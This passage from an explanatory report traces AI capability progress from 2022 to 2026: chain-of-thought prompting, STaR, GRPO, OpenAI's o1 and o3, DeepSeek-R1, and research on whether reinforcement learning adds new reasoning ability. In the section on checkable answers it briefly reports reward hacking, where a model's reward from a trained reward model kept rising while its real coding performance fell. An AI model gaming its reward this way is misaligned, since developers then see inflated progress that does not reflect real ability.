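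This method can be coarse. Toolformer scored 40.4 on ASDiv with a calculator and 14.8 with its tools switched off, just above GPT-3's 14.0. By the same calculation, the training alone would be equivalent to more than 20 times the compute, which is the same bound as for the version with a calculator.

As with InstructGPT, a large gain can also mean that extra compute is a poor way to improve at the task. OPT, for example, was trained with seven times as much compute as GPT-J but scored lower on ASDiv. The ratio has little meaning for questions that depend on today's date, because a model can't learn the current date from any amount of pretraining. The same problem often arises with agents, since there is no larger model to compare with if a model without tools can't do the task at all. When Davidson and colleagues extrapolated from a fitted trend instead of using a lower bound, they got an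 estimate of 1,200,000 for one combination of techniques on MATH, and they considered some of these estimates implausible.

The gains also cannot simply be multiplied, because the techniques may all fix the same mistakes. If they worked independently, three techniques with gains of 20, 9 and 26 would have a combined gain of 4,680. Davidson and colleagues suspected diminishing returns but had too little data to measure them.

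### Step changes or a smooth curve

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made such techniques a central part of his forecast in *From GPT-4 to AGI*, the first chapter of his 2024 essay series Situational Awareness. He divided progress into three parts: more computing power, more efficient training, and what he called "unhobbling", removing obstacles that keep a model from using abilities it already has. Computing power and training efficiency had each been growing roughly threefold a year. He thought unhobbling produced "step-changes in usefulness" on top of those trends.

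His examples included RLHF, chain of thought, tools, scaffolds and longer transcripts. His best evidence came from METR's tests of agents built on the same base model, GPT-4. The base model alone completed 5% of the tasks, the version released in 2023 completed 20%, and later versions with better post-training, tools and scaffolds completed nearly 40%. This is good evidence that the gains were large, but three measurements aren't enough to tell whether they came in a few large steps or many small ones.

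Aschenbrenner also gave a reason why economic value might jump even if ability did not. Companies need time to reorganise their work around an AI that can do only part of a job. An AI that could join a company like a remote employee would require much less reorganisation. If such a system arrived before companies had finished adapting to its predecessors, much of the value of several generations of AI could appear at once.

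The main objection is that many separate improvements, each sudden in itself, can add up to a smooth curve. If improvements of equal size arrive at random times, the yearly total will typically vary by about half when the average is four a year, but by only about a tenth when it is 100. Aschenbrenner similarly said that individual discoveries in training efficiency look random but the long-run trend is a straight line. Davidson and colleagues pointed out that successive techniques could give continuous improvement. For example, one group trained a model to check whether solutions to mathematics problems had the right answer, and another later improved on this by checking each step of the reasoning.

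The objection is stronger for a broad average than for a single task. SWE-agent raised GPT-4 Turbo's success rate on SWE-bench more than ninefold, which a programmer would notice, but this would barely change an index that also covers translation and general knowledge. Progress is also smooth only if no single improvement is much larger than the rest. Davidson and colleagues found very uneven gains, although their highest figures are the least reliable.

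Developers can also release a new capability gradually, so that even a sudden improvement reaches users over time. OpenAI gave plugins to a small group first, then added others from a waiting list over several months.

In 2024, Aschenbrenner estimated that models could reason coherently for only hundreds of tokens, which he compared to a person thinking for a few minutes. He expected this remaining obstacle to matter especially, since a model that could use millions of tokens could do the equivalent of months of work. He thought a small amount of reinforcement learning might be enough to overcome it, by teaching models to plan and to notice their own mistakes.

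## 2024–2025: Training models to reason

In September 2024, a few months after Aschenbrenner's essay, OpenAI announced o1, a model it had trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. The training built mainly on two findings that were at least two years old: models solve harder problems when they write out their working, and a model can learn from its own correct solutions.

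### Chain-of-thought prompting

A model does roughly the same amount of computation for every token it produces, so it does very little on a hard problem if it answers in one word. If it first writes out its intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, it does more computation and can build on its partial results.

In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) found that a prompt was enough to produce this behaviour. They put a few worked examples, usually eight, before each question and wrote out the reasoning in each. One test question asked how many apples a cafeteria has if it starts with 23, uses 20 and buys 6 more. The model answered 27 when the examples gave only answers. When the examples included reasoning, it subtracted 20 from 23, added 6 and answered 9.

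Chain-of-thought prompting more than doubled the scores of the largest GPT-3 and PaLM models on GSM8K, a set of school math problems. It helped little on single-step problems and sometimes lowered scores. Only models with around 100 billion parameters or more benefited, because smaller ones wrote fluent but illogical reasoning.

The extra computation alone was not enough. The score barely changed when the researchers had a model print a row of dots before its answer, or give its reasoning after the answer. They also read 50 solutions that had reached the right answer and found sound reasoning in all but two. Checking the final answer therefore usually selects for good reasoning too, which makes it possible to train on such checks.

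### Training on a model's own solutions

*STaR* (2022), short for Self-Taught Reasoner, turned this into a training method. A model receives a few worked examples and writes reasoned solutions to many problems, so people don't have to write thousands of solutions by hand. When the model gets a problem wrong, the developer gives it the correct answer, and it tries to write reasoning that leads there. The developer then trains the model on the solutions that reached the right answer and repeats the process with the improved model.

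The starting model must already succeed more often than chance, or it won't produce good reasoning to train on. GPT-2, OpenAI's predecessor to GPT-3, could not improve this way even on arithmetic. So this kind of training, like instruction tuning, did not work until models were larger. The method also works badly on yes-or-no questions, because a model often guesses the right answer and the training data fills up with poor reasoning.

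### Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards

STaR trains only on successes. Reinforcement learning can also use the failures, by making them less likely. With verifiable rewards, the developer collects problems whose answers a program can check, and repeats three steps:

1. The model writes several answers to the same problem.
2. The program gives each answer a reward, usually 1 if it is correct and 0 if not.
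3. The training algorithm makes answers that beat the group's average more likely, and the others less likely.

A widely used algorithm for the third step is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). It comes from Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, most of them at the Chinese AI company DeepSeek. GRPO gives each answer an "advantage":

A_i = (r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_G)) / std(r_1, …, r_G)

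Here r_i is the reward for answer i, G is the number of answers in the group, and std is the standard deviation of their rewards. Suppose the model writes eight answers and two are correct. The mean reward is 2/8 = 0.25, and the standard deviation is the square root of 0.25 × 0.75, or 0.433. The advantages are then:

- each correct answer: (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = +1.73
- each wrong answer: (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58

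Training makes the tokens in the two correct answers more likely and those in the six wrong answers less likely. If only one answer had been correct, its advantage would have been 2.65, so a correct answer has a larger effect when correct answers are rarer. If all eight answers are right, or all eight wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

The method therefore needs problems that the model solves some of the time. If the model succeeds on 1% of attempts, a group of eight attempts has a 7.7% chance of containing a success. If it succeeds once in 10,000 attempts, the chance is 0.08%, and almost all the computing power is wasted.

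The advantage enters a larger objective, which GRPO maximises:

objective = average of min( ratio × A, clip(ratio, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A ) − β × divergence

The ratio is the probability the model now gives to an answer, divided by the probability it gave when it wrote the answer. The clip function keeps the ratio between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. If ε is 0.2, making a correct answer more than 20% likelier doesn't increase the objective any further, which limits how much a single batch can change the model. The last term penalises the model for diverging from a reference model, as in InstructGPT's training.

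PPO, the older algorithm that OpenAI used for InstructGPT, needs a second network, typically as large as the model, to estimate how well an answer should score. GRPO instead uses the average score of a group of answers to the same prompt. According to the book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), this saves memory, but developers often run GRPO with far more answers per prompt, because an answer's advantage is measured entirely against the others in its group.

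The first results were modest. In February 2024, Shao and colleagues reported that GRPO raised the scores of a model with 7 billion parameters from 46.8% to 51.7% on the competition problems in MATH, and from 82.9% to 88.2% on GSM8K.

### OpenAI's o1

OpenAI disclosed little about how it trained o1. Its announcement, *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), explains that reinforcement learning taught the model to correct its mistakes, break down difficult steps and try another approach when one failed. It does not specify the algorithm, dataset or cost, and OpenAI showed users only a summary of the model's reasoning.

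The main result was on AIME, an exam for the best mathematics students in American high schools. It has 15 problems, and every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. On the 2024 exams, OpenAI's earlier model, GPT-4o, solved 12% of the problems on average, and o1 solved 74%. A table in the same announcement gives GPT-4o 9.3%. o1 reached 83% with a majority vote over 64 attempts, and 93% when a trained scoring function ranked 1,000 attempts.

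On Codeforces, a site for programming contests, o1's estimated rating was 1,673, higher than 89% of human competitors. GPT-4o's was 808, higher than 11%. On GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions that are hard even for people with PhDs, o1 scored 77.3%, compared with 50.6% for GPT-4o. The gain was much larger in physics (59.5% to 92.8%) than in biology (61.6% to 69.2%), perhaps because physics questions need more calculation. The score on MMLU, which mostly tests knowledge, rose by less than three points.

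OpenAI also published two charts of o1's AIME accuracy, one against the amount of reinforcement learning and one against inference compute. In both, accuracy rose steadily as compute was repeatedly multiplied. The ability had grown gradually during training, but the public saw a jump from 12% to 74% because OpenAI released a model that was already far along the curve.

More attempts also helped in programming. OpenAI trained a version of o1 further on programming and entered it in the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics under the contestants' rules, which allowed 50 submissions per problem. It scored 213 points, about the middle of the field. If it had chosen its submissions at random, it would have averaged 156. With 10,000 submissions per problem, it scored 362, above the gold medal threshold.

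In blind comparisons with GPT-4o, raters strongly preferred o1-preview, the early version of o1 that OpenAI released, for mathematics, coding and data analysis, but not for some writing and language tasks. o1 also did poorly on ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles in which the solver works out a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and applies it to a new grid. *OpenAI o1 Results*, by ARC Prize, which runs the test, contrasts o1's modest scores there with its large gains in mathematics and programming.

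### The disputes over o3

Three months later, on 20 December 2024, OpenAI presented o3. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports that the model solved 75.7% of 100 ARC-AGI puzzles that were not public, and 87.5% with about 172 times as much compute. OpenAI's models had taken four years to go from 0% with GPT-3 to 5% with GPT-4o. François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, called the result a "step-function increase" and thought that no amount of extra compute would have got GPT-4 to these scores.

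In the cheaper setup, o3 made six attempts at each puzzle, and in the more expensive one it made 1,024. Dividing the token counts by the number of attempts gives about 56,000 tokens per attempt in both cases, far more than the hundreds in Aschenbrenner's estimate.

The cost was hard to establish because OpenAI had not yet set a price. Willison (2024), in *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB*, quoted a launch figure of $6,677 for the cheaper run on 400 public puzzles, or about $17 each. In March 2025 ARC Prize switched to o1-pro's much higher prices, and the estimate for the 1,024-attempt setup rose to about $30,000 a puzzle, according to Dataconomy. In December 2025 ARC Prize switched again, to o3-pro's prices, which put the cost of the non-public puzzles at $26 each with six attempts and $4,560 each with 1,024. ARC Prize had paid people about $5 per puzzle.

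There are several reasons to be careful with the ARC-AGI result:

- OpenAI had trained this o3 on 75% of the public training puzzles. That is what those puzzles are for, but ARC Prize had not tested a version without this training, so nobody outside OpenAI could tell how much it helped.
- The earlier scores near zero belonged to general language models. Simple programs that tried many possible rules had reached up to 50% years before, and a large ensemble of cheap programs from a public contest could reach 81%.
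- The o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 was a different model, as OpenAI confirmed to ARC Prize (ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 with ARC-AGI*). It scored 41% at its low compute setting and 53% at medium, and less than 3% on the harder ARC-AGI-2, according to The Decoder.

The released model's scores were still far above GPT-4o's 5%, but much of the December score depended on a version of the model and a budget that customers never got.

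The second disputed record was on FrontierMath, a collection of unpublished problems, many of which would take a specialist hours or days. OpenAI reported 25.2% for o3, up from a previous best of 2.0%. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, called o3 a step change in reasoning tests and noted that it came only three months after o1 (Interconnects' *OpenAI's o3*).

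OpenAI's funding of the benchmark then became public. A post on the forum LessWrong, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, complained that contributors had not been told and had believed the problems would stay with Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* confirms that OpenAI commissioned and owns 300 of the problems, and can see the solutions to all but 50. Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI admitted that the organisation had made mistakes (The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*). OpenAI's access to the solutions doesn't show that it trained on them, but outsiders couldn't rule this out.

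According to Our World in Data, FrontierMath gives credit only for a correct final answer and lets models run Python code while they work. The benchmark therefore tests models with tools on the kind of checkable problem that suits verifiable rewards.

### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

DeepSeek gave the first detailed public account of such training in January 2025. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes two models. DeepSeek trained the first, R1-Zero, by applying GRPO to a large base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, without instruction tuning it first.

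DeepSeek prompted the model to write its reasoning between one pair of tags and its answer between another. A program gave one reward for a correct answer and another for using the tags. It checked final answers in mathematics against the known ones and ran tests on code. DeepSeek deliberately gave no advice on how to reason and did not ask the model to check its work.

Like o1's, R1-Zero's average score on AIME 2024 rose steadily during training. Over thousands of steps it went from 15.6% to 71.0%, close to o1's 74.4%, and a majority vote over 64 answers raised it to 86.7%. On MATH, accuracy on the easier problems quickly reached 90% to 95% and stayed there, while accuracy on the hardest level rose from about 55% to 90%.

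R1-Zero's answers also grew longer, from hundreds of tokens to thousands, although the reward did not depend on length. Words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as common. "Wait" was almost absent early on, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and became frequent after step 8,000. So a particular habit could appear fairly suddenly while the overall score rose smoothly.

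The results also counted against more complicated explanations of what OpenAI had done. Chollet had suspected that o3 searched through possible chains of thought, using a second model to evaluate them, and that it depended on reasoning examples labelled by experts. OpenAI has not published enough to settle how o3 works, but R1-Zero came close to o1's performance without such a search or expert-labelled examples. DeepSeek had tried a search method like the one in AlphaGo and found it hard to scale, because text has far more possible continuations than a board game has moves. It had also tried rewarding individual steps of reasoning, but found it difficult to define a step or judge whether one was correct.

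DeepSeek trained R1-Zero with GRPO, the same algorithm that had added only about five points to the 7-billion-parameter model's score on MATH a year earlier. This time DeepSeek started with a far stronger base model and trained it for long enough that it learned to write long answers.

### From R1-Zero to R1

R1-Zero was unpleasant to use, because it mixed languages and its reasoning was hard to read. DeepSeek built the second model, R1, from the same base in four stages:

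1. It tuned the base model on a few thousand readable examples of long reasoning. It made many of them from R1-Zero's own correct solutions, which people and another model then edited.
2. It applied the same kind of reinforcement learning as before, with an extra reward for staying in one language. This reward slightly reduced the model's performance.
3. It used the resulting model to write about 600,000 correct reasoning examples, added about 200,000 examples of writing, translation and other general tasks, and tuned the base model again on the whole set.
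4. It ran a final round of reinforcement learning, with automatic checks for reasoning problems and reward models trained on human preferences for everything else.

R1's training therefore combined the new target with the older ones. The model's conversational style of reasoning came partly from the edited examples, and DeepSeek warned that this style might lead users to trust the model too much.

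The training cost little by industry standards. DeepSeek used 512 Nvidia H800 chips for about 198 hours to train R1-Zero and about 80 hours to train R1. Including the work of creating training data, DeepSeek put the total at 147,000 chip-hours, or $294,000 at a rental price of $2 per chip-hour. That total excludes pretraining the base model and earlier experiments on a smaller model.

### What others could reproduce

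DeepSeek released the parameters of both models and showed that other developers could copy much of R1's reasoning ability through ordinary supervised tuning. It tuned smaller open models on R1's 800,000 examples, a process called distillation. One of them, based on the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-32B, scored 72.6% on AIME. When DeepSeek instead applied reinforcement learning directly to a Qwen base model of that size for more than 10,000 steps, the model scored only 47.0%. Even a distilled model with 1.5 billion parameters scored 28.9%, three times GPT-4o's score.

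Other researchers applied the method to new kinds of problems. According to the survey *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025), the SWE-RL project used GRPO to train a model to repair software, using a simple rule to compare each proposed fix with the real one. The model solved 41.0% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, the best result for a medium-sized model at the time.

The most systematic independent test, *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026), used chess. The researchers pretrained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters to predict moves in human games, tuned them to write out possible continuations before choosing a move, and then trained them on chess puzzles with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method. A model received a reward only if every move in its solution was correct. Reinforcement learning substantially raised the share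 of puzzles solved at the first attempt in every run.

For a given amount of reinforcement learning, they could also predict a model's final score fairly well from its error at the end of pretraining, and models pretrained on more data improved faster. They found the same pattern in a language model with 1 billion parameters trained on mathematical text. For the chess model with 20 million parameters, the best share of compute to use for reinforcement learning rose from 5% to 32% as total compute grew.

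These results connect the new target to the older scaling trend. Lower prediction error did not produce reasoning like R1's by default, but it made the later training more effective. Shen and colleagues note that reinforcement learning for language models always starts from a pretrained model, because a random network would almost never produce a correct answer. Their method has to be fitted to finished reinforcement learning runs, so a forecaster in 2022, who had none, could not have used it to predict o1.

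### Which skills improved

DeepSeek made both R1 and V3, its earlier general assistant, from the same base model, so comparing them shows the effect of the new post-training better than comparing o1 with GPT-4o does, although R1 and V3 also differ in their other tuning data. (A later section makes such comparisons on the ECI.) The last column below gives the percentage reduction in errors from V3 to R1, because on a test where V3 already scored 90%, R1 could gain at most 10 points.

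| Test | V3 | R1 | Change in mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (MATH-500) | 90.2 | 97.3 | −72% |
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 39.2 | 79.8 | −67% |
| Chinese mathematics olympiad (CNMO 2024) | 43.2 | 78.8 | −63% |
| Programming problems (LiveCodeBench) | 36.2 | 65.9 | −47% |
| Difficult science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 59.1 | 71.5 | −30% |
| Exam questions in many subjects (MMLU) | 88.5 | 90.8 | −20% |
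| Real software problems (SWE-bench Verified) | 42.0 | 49.2 | −12% |
| Editing code in several languages (Aider) | 49.6 | 53.3 | −7% |
| Short factual questions (SimpleQA) | 24.9 | 30.1 | −7% |
| Following format instructions (IF-Eval) | 86.1 | 83.3 | +20% |

R1 scored about seven points higher than V3 on both MATH-500 and SWE-bench Verified, but this eliminated nearly three quarters of V3's mistakes on MATH-500 and only an eighth on SWE-bench Verified. DeepSeek removed test questions from its training data by looking for matching runs of words, but acknowledges that this would miss paraphrases. The olympiad result is the best evidence that the mathematical gains were real, because that contest took place after the base model's training data cut-off.

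The gains closely match the kinds of tasks that were rewarded in training. DeepSeek's reasoning problems included 26,000 in mathematics, 17,000 from programming contests, 22,000 multiple-choice questions in science and 15,000 logic puzzles. Factual recall improved little, since a model can't use reasoning to find an obscure date it never learned. On a Chinese test of factual questions, the score fell from 68.0% to 63.7%, which DeepSeek attributes to safety training that made R1 refuse some questions. R1 also did worse than V3 at following format instructions, although DeepSeek describes R1's results there as impressive.

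Open-ended writing appears to be an exception. On AlpacaEval, a test of such writing, R1's win rate rose from 70.0% to 87.6%, with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge. DeepSeek credits this to reinforcement learning carrying over to other skills. That may be partly right, but R1 was also trained on new writing examples and, in a final round, on human preferences, and no experiment separated the effects.

### Why a checkable answer matters

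Developers can train a model on many more answers when the checking is automatic. In its experiment on the 32-billion-parameter model, DeepSeek sampled 16 answers to each of 32 questions at every step, for a total of more than five million answers over 10,000 steps. Human raters like those who ranked responses for InstructGPT could not have graded so many long solutions.

A trained reward model can grade large numbers of answers, but longer training gives a model more opportunity to exploit the reward model's errors. When DeepSeek used a reward model for helpfulness, the reward kept rising while the model's performance on Codeforces problems fell. DeepSeek used no trained reward model for R1-Zero because of this risk, which is much lower with a program that compares the model's numerical answer with the correct one.

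How well a check works depends on the type of answer. A random guess on an AIME problem has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being right. On a question with four options, an average of two in eight guesses will be right. When two are, GRPO gives each the same advantage, 1.73, as a sound solution in the earlier example. These lucky guesses add noise to the training, much as yes-or-no questions did for STaR. DeepSeek left mathematical proofs out of its training data because their correctness was difficult to check automatically.

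Software engineering falls between these cases. Tests can often check a bug fix, but the problems are harder to collect and take longer to check than mathematics questions. DeepSeek had trained R1 on very little reinforcement learning data of this kind and expected the model's successor to do better at software engineering.

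## 2025–2026: New ability or latent ability, and how far it scales

R1-Zero improved from solving 16% of AIME problems to 71%, although DeepSeek had given it no examples of good reasoning. Researchers disagreed about why. The base model may already have been able to solve most of those problems but rarely did so, in which case reinforcement learning made it use a latent ability more reliably. Or reinforcement learning may have taught the model to solve problems it couldn't solve before.

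Forecasts depend on whether training after pretraining releases latent ability or creates new ability. If it only releases ability built up during pretraining, gains must slow as less of that ability remains to be released. Capability would jump once, and further progress would again depend on pretraining. If it creates new ability, gains could continue for as long as developers can find suitable problems and pay for the computing power.

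### Counting many attempts

Researchers usually test for latent ability by letting a model try each problem many times. Pass@k is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts, so pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. If a single attempt succeeds with probability p, then:

chance of at least one success in k attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^k

In practice, testers don't know p. They collect n attempts at each problem, count the c correct ones, and calculate:

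pass@k = average of 1 − (n − c choose k) / (n choose k)

The fraction is the chance that k attempts drawn at random from the n would all be wrong.

A base model can trail badly at one attempt and still lead at 256. In this invented example, half the problems on a test are easier and half are harder:

| | Base model | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Success per attempt, easier half | 20% | 80% |
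| Success per attempt, harder half | 1% | 0.1% |
| Pass@1 | 11% | 40% |
| Pass@16 | 56% | 51% |
| Pass@256 | 96% | 61% |

The trained model is nearly four times as accurate as the base model, so it is the better choice for anyone who wants one good answer. But training cut the success rate on the harder half of the test to a tenth of what it was, and with 256 attempts the base model solves far more of the problems.

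### Evidence for latent ability

Shao and colleagues had noticed a pattern like this while developing GRPO. Yue, Chen and colleagues looked for it systematically in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025), testing openly available models with up to 32 billion parameters on mathematics, programming and problems that include images. The trained models did better when given one attempt, but the base models caught up and overtook them within tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva mathematics test, a base model with 32 billion parameters was about nine points ahead of its trained version at 128 attempts.

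In one experiment they applied GRPO to a base model with 7 billion parameters, using 2,000 competition problems, and tested it on 821 others:

| Training steps | New problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@256 | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2 | 69.1 | 9.9 | 67.2 |
| 150 | 25.1 | 68.3 | 26.1 | 66.3 |
| 300 | 27.1 | 66.6 | 33.6 | 65.3 |
| 450 | 28.3 | 63.9 | 42.5 | 64.3 |

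Accuracy on a single attempt nearly tripled on new problems, while the share of problems the model could solve in 256 attempts fell by five percentage points. In a separate comparison on the 30 AIME problems from 2024, a base model solved 23 with repeated attempts, and its trained version solved 19, all among those 23. The base model also gave a high probability to the trained version's solutions, although the researchers checked this on only two problems.

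With distillation, by contrast, a model tuned on R1's solutions solved more problems than its base model, however many attempts both had. Yue and colleagues concluded that a stronger teacher can teach a model new ways of reasoning, while reinforcement learning, as developers then practised it, stayed within what the base model could already do.

Even if reinforcement learning only releases latent ability, it left much of that ability unused. The base model solved 69% of the new problems at least once in 256 attempts, but none of the six training algorithms that Yue and colleagues compared raised the single-attempt score above about 28%. A perfect method for releasing latent ability would have added about 40 points more.

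The evidence that training narrows a model's abilities is weaker than the evidence that it mostly brings out abilities the model already had. Most of the gain in single-attempt accuracy on new problems came in the first 150 steps, during which the share of problems solved within 256 attempts fell by less than a point. Three of the six algorithms finished slightly above the base model on the 256-attempt measure. The larger losses came later, and by step 450 the model had gone through the same 2,000 problems about 29 times and was far more accurate on them than on new problems. Some of the narrowing may come from training too long on too little data.

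### Lucky answers

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) objected that pass@k counts lucky answers as successes. A program that guessed AIME answers at random would solve about 64% of the problems within 1,024 attempts. Over hundreds of attempts, a base model will sometimes reach the right number through bad reasoning, even though its wrong answers aren't random.

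They therefore counted an attempt only if both the answer and the reasoning were correct. Another AI model judged the reasoning, and the researchers checked the reliability of its judgments by hand. By this stricter measure, a trained model with 32 billion parameters scored higher than its base model at every number of attempts up to 1,024.

Wen and colleagues also proved that GRPO, which rewards only the answer, still favours sound reasoning if sound reasoning leads to the right answer more often than unsound reasoning does. Suppose a model reasons soundly in 20% of its attempts, and that 90% of those attempts and 10% of the rest reach the right answer. Then 26% of all attempts are correct, and nearly a third of the correct ones use unsound reasoning. In a large group of attempts, the average advantage is +1.46 for sound reasoning and −0.36 for unsound reasoning, so training makes sound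 reasoning more common.

Yue and colleagues had anticipated the problem of lucky answers. They read each model's solutions to the hardest school mathematics problems it had solved, and found at least one valid solution for 24 of the base model's 25 problems and 23 of the trained model's 25. They found the same pattern in programming, where a program has to pass a set of tests and is very unlikely to pass by chance. Luck therefore probably inflates base models' scores on mathematics tests with short numerical answers, but it doesn't explain the whole pattern.

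### Longer training and harder problems

Another reply is that the early experiments were too short and too narrow. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) describes ProRL, a project that trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for about 2,000 steps on a mixture of reasoning tasks. ProRL's developers reported solution strategies beyond those of the base model. According to Wen and colleagues, the developers also acknowledged some loss in performance when the model was given many attempts.

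Nobody outside the companies that make them knows exactly what most base models saw in pretraining, so it is hard to tell whether an ability is new. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, avoided this problem by training small, 100-million-parameter models entirely on computer-generated arithmetic problems. A problem might describe how many animals of each kind live in several places and ask for a total. The researchers varied the difficulty by changing the number of arithmetic operations, and counted a solution as correct only if every step was right.

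In pretraining, the models saw problems with 2 to 10 operations. The researchers then used GRPO on problems from one of four difficulty ranges and measured pass@128:

- On new problems with 2 to 10 operations, reinforcement learning improved accuracy at one attempt but never improved pass@128. The base model could already solve nearly all of these problems in 128 attempts.
- Training on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the base model occasionally solved, raised pass@128 on those problems and also on problems with 15 to 20 operations, which the base model almost never solved. The largest gain was 42%.
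- Training on problems that were much easier or much harder than this worked less well.

A model trained with GRPO learns nothing from problems it always solves or never solves, so the useful problems are those it solves only some of the time. As the model improves, harder problems become useful.

The experiment also showed that reinforcement learning could carry a skill over to a new setting only if pretraining had included enough problems in that setting. The researchers wrote problems with the same underlying arithmetic but a different setting, such as a school instead of a zoo. When problems in the new setting made up none of the pretraining data, or only 0.1%, the skill did not carry over. When very simple problems in the new setting made up 1%, the model learned to solve even 20-operation problems there. The models were tiny and the tasks artificial, but the results offer an explanation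 for the conflicting findings. The popular mathematics and programming tests resemble material that is common in pretraining data, which leaves reinforcement learning little to add when a model is allowed many attempts at each problem.

Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, applied a similar idea to models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They first gave each model 256 attempts at each training problem to find those it could barely solve or just failed to solve. They then tuned it on a stronger model's solutions to about 20 of these problems, ran GRPO on problems in a suitable range of difficulty, and repeated the whole process twice. Averaged over five models, pass@256 rose by 9.8 points over the base model, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5. The result shows that a very small amount of outside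 help can let reinforcement learning extend what a model can solve, but because the stronger model supplied solutions in every round, it doesn't show that reinforcement learning could have found them by itself.

### Why pass@k can't settle the dispute

The most recent evidence supports both sides. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained two models with 12 and 14 billion parameters on 48,000 mathematics problems. Usually, accuracy at one attempt (pass@1) rose and pass@1024 fell, especially in mathematics. But on BoxNet, a task the 14-billion-parameter model rarely solved before training, that model's pass@1 rose from 3.8% to 9.9% and its pass@1024 from 34.0% to 51.0%. Adding 5,000 programming problems to the training data also reversed the effect on pass@1024 in a programming test.

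They also compared the strategies that the 14-billion-parameter model used before and after training, using 16 answers to each of 240 questions. Training reduced the average number of different strategies per question from 3.24 to 2.66, but 12.7% of the trained model's answers used a strategy absent from the base model's 16 answers to the same question. On one programming question, all 16 base answers compared every pair of positions directly, while 11 of the trained model's answers used binary search, which is much faster.

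Those strategies may not have been new, because a strategy that a base model uses in 5% of its answers has a 44% chance of not appearing in a sample of 16 answers. Cheng and colleagues make the same point about pass@k with a mathematical model in which an AI first chooses a strategy and then carries it out. In this model, reinforcement learning changes how often the AI chooses each strategy but never adds one, and pass@k can still rise or fall.

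Suppose, for example, that only one strategy solves a problem, and a base model chooses it once in 10,000 attempts. The model has about a 10% chance of solving the problem in 1,024 attempts. If training makes the strategy a hundred times more common, that chance rises to almost 100%. The increase in pass@1024 looks like a new ability, although the base model already used the strategy occasionally.

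Latent ability is therefore a matter of degree. A language model gives almost any text some probability, so with enough attempts even a very weak model would write a correct proof. In practice, the number of attempts needed is what matters. A user can draw out an ability that succeeds once in five attempts by asking again, but if a base model succeeds only once in a million attempts, ordinary reinforcement learning will almost never produce a success to reward, and the ability is effectively absent.

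Sometimes a model lacks something quite specific. In *Where RL Breaks*, Wang and Chen (2026) searched the answers of models trained by reinforcement learning for phrases that predicted failure. One model with 4 billion parameters wrote "the inverse of A", from matrix algebra, in 56 answers and got all 56 wrong. More reinforcement learning alone had not fixed such failures. Wang and Chen looked up the phrases in a large collection of pretraining text, trained the base model on 35 million tokens of the surrounding passages, and repeated the reinforcement learning. The model then used "the inverse of A" in 2,219 answers and got half of them right. Average gains on whole tests were about two points or less, but they were larger than the gains from the same amount of unselected text in 10 of 11 comparisons.

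### How pretraining affects the learning curve

The chess experiments by Shen and colleagues suggest that the choice between pretraining and reinforcement learning is a false one. The researchers could calculate the probability a model gave to every legal move and see how training changed it. On easy puzzles, reinforcement learning mostly strengthened correct moves that were already among the model's top three. On hard puzzles, it sometimes raised a correct move from a probability below 5% into the top three, and sometimes strengthened a wrong move instead. These effects partly cancel out over many attempts. For all but the smallest models, pass@16 stayed nearly flat during reinforcement learning, and extra pretraining often raised it more.

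Their scaling law describes accuracy at one attempt:

score = f(pretraining error) + g(model size, pretraining tokens) × (log C − log C_ref)

Here C is the compute spent on reinforcement learning, C_ref is a fixed reference amount, and the logarithms are base 10. f is the score at the reference amount, and g is the number of points that each tenfold increase in C adds. Lower pretraining error means a higher f, and more pretraining tokens mean a higher g. At the largest reference amount tested, ranking the models by pretraining error gave almost the same order as ranking them by their scores after reinforcement learning (the rank correlation had an absolute value of 0.99).

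Suppose one model scores 40% at the reference amount of reinforcement learning and gains 5 points per tenfold increase, while another, pretrained for longer, scores 50% and gains 8 points. The weaker model needs 100 times the reference amount to reach 50%. With that much, the stronger model scores 66%.

According to the formula, the best share of a budget to spend on reinforcement learning rises from about 20% for a model with 50 million parameters to 28% for one with 680 million. If this holds for large models, the abilities gained in pretraining and the gains from reinforcement learning grow together, and a developer who neglected pretraining would make reinforcement learning less effective. But the formula is only a local approximation, because it adds the same number of points for every tenfold increase, which can't continue as scores approach 100%.

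### S-shaped curves

Khatri and colleagues studied how the gains run out, in experiments that used more than 400,000 hours of graphics-chip time. For a fixed model and a fixed set of problems, they found that the pass rate follows an S-shaped curve:

R = R_0 + (A − R_0) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

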